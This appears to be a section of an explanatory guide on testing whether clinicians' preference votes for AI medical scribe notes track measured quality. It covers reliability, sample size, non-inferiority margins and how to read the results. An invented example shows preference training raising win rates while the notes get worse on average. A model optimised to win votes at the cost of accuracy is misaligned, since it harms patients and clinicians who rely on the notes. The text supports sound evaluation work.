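The company should publish the whole plan before anyone sees a result, as Ekstrom urges hospitals to do before they introduce a scribe. With three measures and several ways to calculate each, the company could otherwise easily find a calculation that favours the new model.

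### Three meanings of "track"

People who ask whether win rates track quality may mean any of three things:

- Within pairs: does the preferred note usually have the higher score?
- Across systems: do scribes with higher win rates write better notes on average?
- Across checkpoints: as training raises one model's win rate, do its notes get better?

The answers can differ, as in the invented example below. Five scribes each write notes for the same ten visits, and clinicians compare them with notes from one baseline, the company's model before preference training. The clinicians always choose the note with the higher score.

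| Compared with the baseline | Visits won | Visits lost | Win rate | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 6, by 2 points each | 4, by 1 point each | 60% | +0.8 |
| Middle checkpoint | 7, by 1 point each | 3, by 2 points each | 70% | +0.1 |
| Final checkpoint | 8, by 1 point each | 2, by 8 points each | 80% | −0.8 |
| Competitor X | 3, by 1 point each | 7, by 3 points each | 30% | −1.8 |
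| Competitor Y | 9, by 3 points each | 1, by 1 point | 90% | +2.6 |

Within each pair, the preferred note is always the better one. The three finished products, X, the company's final model and Y, also come in the same order on win rate and quality. But across the checkpoints, the notes get worse on average as the win rate climbs from 60% to 80%, because the model wins more visits by a little and loses a few by a lot.

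A hospital choosing between products needs to know whether win rates agree with measured note quality across systems, while a company deciding whether to continue training needs to know whether they agree across checkpoints. For anyone who wants to use votes as training data, it matters whether the preferred note within each pair is also the one that scores higher on quality. Developers often have evidence for one of these kinds of agreement and assume the other two.

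Noise can produce weak agreement on single notes but strong agreement between averages, because random errors largely cancel out over many visits.

Gutierrez and colleagues offer some evidence on whether preference tracks measured quality across systems, though not for clinical notes. They ranked thousands of language models by average score on five standard benchmarks, and again by preference. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the rank correlations between the two were only 0.04 to 0.20. When the team gave more weight to the questions that best predicted preference, the correlations rose to between 0.33 and 0.71 on models it had not used to set the weights. So part of the original mismatch came from how the benchmarks averaged their questions. However, the preferences were simulated by reward models that scored each model's answers. The benchmarks also tested subjects like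 mathematics and science, which people may not have in mind when they call an answer helpful.

The number of observations also depends on the question. A comparison of ten scribes has ten observations, even if each scribe wrote a thousand notes, and with ten observations a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Checkpoints from a single training run provide even less independent evidence, because each is trained from the one before. The before-and-after study can only show what happened to one model in one run, so a claim about preference training in general would require several runs, preferably starting from different models.

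### How high a correlation to expect

Researchers who examine agreement within pairs will probably calculate a correlation between votes and scores, and it will probably look low. Random error alone can cause that. An observed score is a true value plus error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, they don't make the measures rise and fall together, but they do add variance to each, which lowers the correlation:

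observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Revelle and Condon (2014) derive this formula in *Reliability* and give an early use of it. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found a correlation of 0.52 between brothers on mental traits, which rose to 0.81 after he corrected for the unreliability of the measurements.

For clinical notes, let x be one physician's PDSQI-9 score, which has a single-rater reliability of 0.57. Let y be one clinician's vote, and suppose its reliability is 0.50, meaning that two clinicians would agree on about three quarters of evenly matched pairs. Even if preference tracked quality perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.53, the square root of 0.57 × 0.50. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore not be evidence that preference diverges from quality.

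The ceiling is lower when the vote has to predict the difference between two notes' scores, as it does within pairs. A difference contains the errors of both scores, while subtraction removes much of what the two notes have in common, such as an easy visit that makes both of them good. Revelle and Condon give the reliability of a difference as

(reliability of A + reliability of B − 2 × r) / (2 × (1 − r))

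where r is the correlation between the two scores. If both scores have a reliability of 0.57 and r is 0.3, the difference has a reliability of only 0.39, and perfect tracking would appear as a correlation of about 0.44.

A researcher can divide the observed correlation by its ceiling to estimate the true one, but the estimate depends heavily on the reliabilities. If the vote's reliability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.33 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97. The study should therefore have a second voter and a second scorer judge perhaps 200 of the visits, so that it can measure both reliabilities instead of taking them from other studies.

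Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* passes on warnings that corrected correlations are unsuitable for significance tests, aren't directly comparable with uncorrected ones, and are no substitute for precise measurement. The correction formula also assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated, so it can't remove the effect of a misreading or a taste that affects both.

### How many visits and raters

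Sample size is easy to neglect. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* cites a review of 142 studies in which people evaluated language models in healthcare. Missing sample-size calculations were one of the main gaps that review found. The instrument's own team planned for at least 84 ratings from each of five physicians, but chose that number to estimate agreement between raters, not to tell two versions of a model apart.

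For a comparison of paired notes, the usual formula is

number of pairs = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / smallest difference worth detecting)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power), with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm. If the differences in average score between the two notes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the five-point scale, detecting a difference of 0.05 points, the size of the gap in Suki's comparison with physicians, takes about 785 pairs. Detecting 0.1 points takes about 197.

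A study needs a similar number of preference votes. Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 783 decisive votes, or 979 comparisons if a fifth of them end in ties. Suki's study had 163 decisive votes, which is enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 61%, but not 55%.

These figures assume that every vote is independent, and votes by the same clinician aren't. Someone who likes bullet points will favour the version that uses them on visit after visit. Statisticians call this clustering, and they allow for it by dividing the number of votes by

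1 + (votes per rater − 1) × correlation between votes by the same rater

Even a tiny correlation between votes from the same rater matters when each rater votes often. With a correlation of 0.02, 783 votes from ten clinicians are equivalent to about 308 independent votes, while 783 votes from 40 clinicians are equivalent to about 571. Ten clinicians could never provide the equivalent of more than 500 independent votes, however many votes they cast, so recruiting more raters is usually better than asking each one for more votes.

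With 40 voters, the company would need about 1,260 decisive votes. It could sample 1,600 visits and give each voter 40 of them. Another 40 clinicians could each score both notes from 32 visits. At ten minutes per note, the scoring would take each clinician about 11 hours. This is expensive, and a company that only wants to detect a win rate of 60% and a change of 0.1 points could manage with about 270 visits, though it might miss smaller changes.

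Testing many items also raises the chance of a false positive. If nothing had changed and the nine PDQI-9 items were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one showed a "significant" difference. The company should name in advance the few comparisons that will decide the question, and treat the others as hints for the next study.

### Testing that accuracy did not fall

Accuracy and thoroughness should be among those few, and each needs its own result. An average of nine items does not change if accuracy falls by 0.4 points and the other eight items rise by 0.05 each. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a construct separately, and Cronbach and Meehl wanted separate evidence for each kind of inference drawn from a test. The company can reasonably average organization, comprehensibility and succinctness into one readability score, since a loss on one may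 be worth a gain on another.

An ordinary significance test can't show that accuracy held up. Suppose accuracy fell by 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to +0.10. The fall isn't significant, but the interval includes a fall five times as large. A small, careless study would nearly always find no significant fall, and the company could then announce that it had found no loss of accuracy.

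A non-inferiority test requires the company to show that accuracy has not fallen by more than a margin set before the study, perhaps 0.1 points. The new version passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies above −0.1. An estimate of −0.03 with an interval from −0.08 to +0.02 passes, and the result in the previous paragraph fails. If the differences in accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the true change is zero, the test needs about 503 pairs for 80% power, before allowing for clustering.

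No formula can set the margin. The choice depends on how much harm a less accurate note might cause and what the hospital gains in return, so people who use the notes, including patients, should have a say in it. An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If one note in 40 dropped from 5 to 1 for accuracy and the rest stayed the same, the mean would fall by 0.1.

For this reason, the study needs a second margin, for the share of notes with a serious error. Suppose that share is 10% for both versions, errors in one version's note are unrelated to errors in the other's, and the company would accept a rise of up to three percentage points. The study would then need about 1,570 visits, nearly the whole sample, before allowing for clustering. Requiring the new version to pass both tests doesn't increase the risk of approving a worse one, but it makes a good version more likely to fail.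 If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a good version has only a 64% chance of passing both.

Poor measurement helps the new version pass a non-inferiority test. Scorers who gave every note a 5, for example, would find no fall in accuracy. The planted errors guard against this, because the company can claim that accuracy held up only if its scorers noticed those errors.

### Reading the results

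Suppose the win rate rises and the instrument score falls. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment didn't test the prediction properly. They add that a disappointing correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is flawed.

The rest of the design helps to explain why the win rate and the quality scores disagree. If the scorers caught the planted errors and the new notes contain more real ones, the fault is probably in the win rate. If the new notes have fewer errors and lost points only for succinctness, the problem is more likely the assumption that note quality is one thing, when clinicians and the form weight its parts differently. If the scorers missed the planted errors, the company should repeat the scoring before drawing any conclusion. Cronbach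 and Meehl warn test developers against deciding every conflict in favour of their own test, and the advice applies both to companies that sell scribes and to researchers who build instruments.

Cronbach and Meehl also doubted that a single coefficient could usually express construct validity, so the study should report the pattern across all three measures. In the table, "flat" means the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out any change the company said would matter. If the interval is too wide for that, the result is unclear and no row applies. "Errors" means serious errors. If hallucinations and omissions moved in opposite directions, the study should interpret them separately.

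| Instrument score | Errors | Conclusion if the win rate rose | Conclusion if the win rate stayed flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Preference training improved these notes, and the win rate reflected it | The notes improved in ways that voters missed or didn't value |
| Up | Up | The notes are more appealing but less safe, and both groups of readers may share a taste for the new style | The instrument score rose for reasons other than correctness, so the company can't use it to claim success |
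| Flat | Down | The notes are more correct, and the instrument may be too coarse to show it | The notes are more correct, though neither group of readers registered it |
| Flat | Up | Preference and correctness diverged, and the instrument missed it | Training made the notes less safe, and only the error count revealed it |
| Down | Down | Voters and the form probably weight the qualities differently, so the company should see which items fell | The notes are more correct but worse in other ways that the items should identify |
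| Down | Up | Preference training made the notes worse while making them more popular | Training made the notes worse, and the win rate failed to register it |
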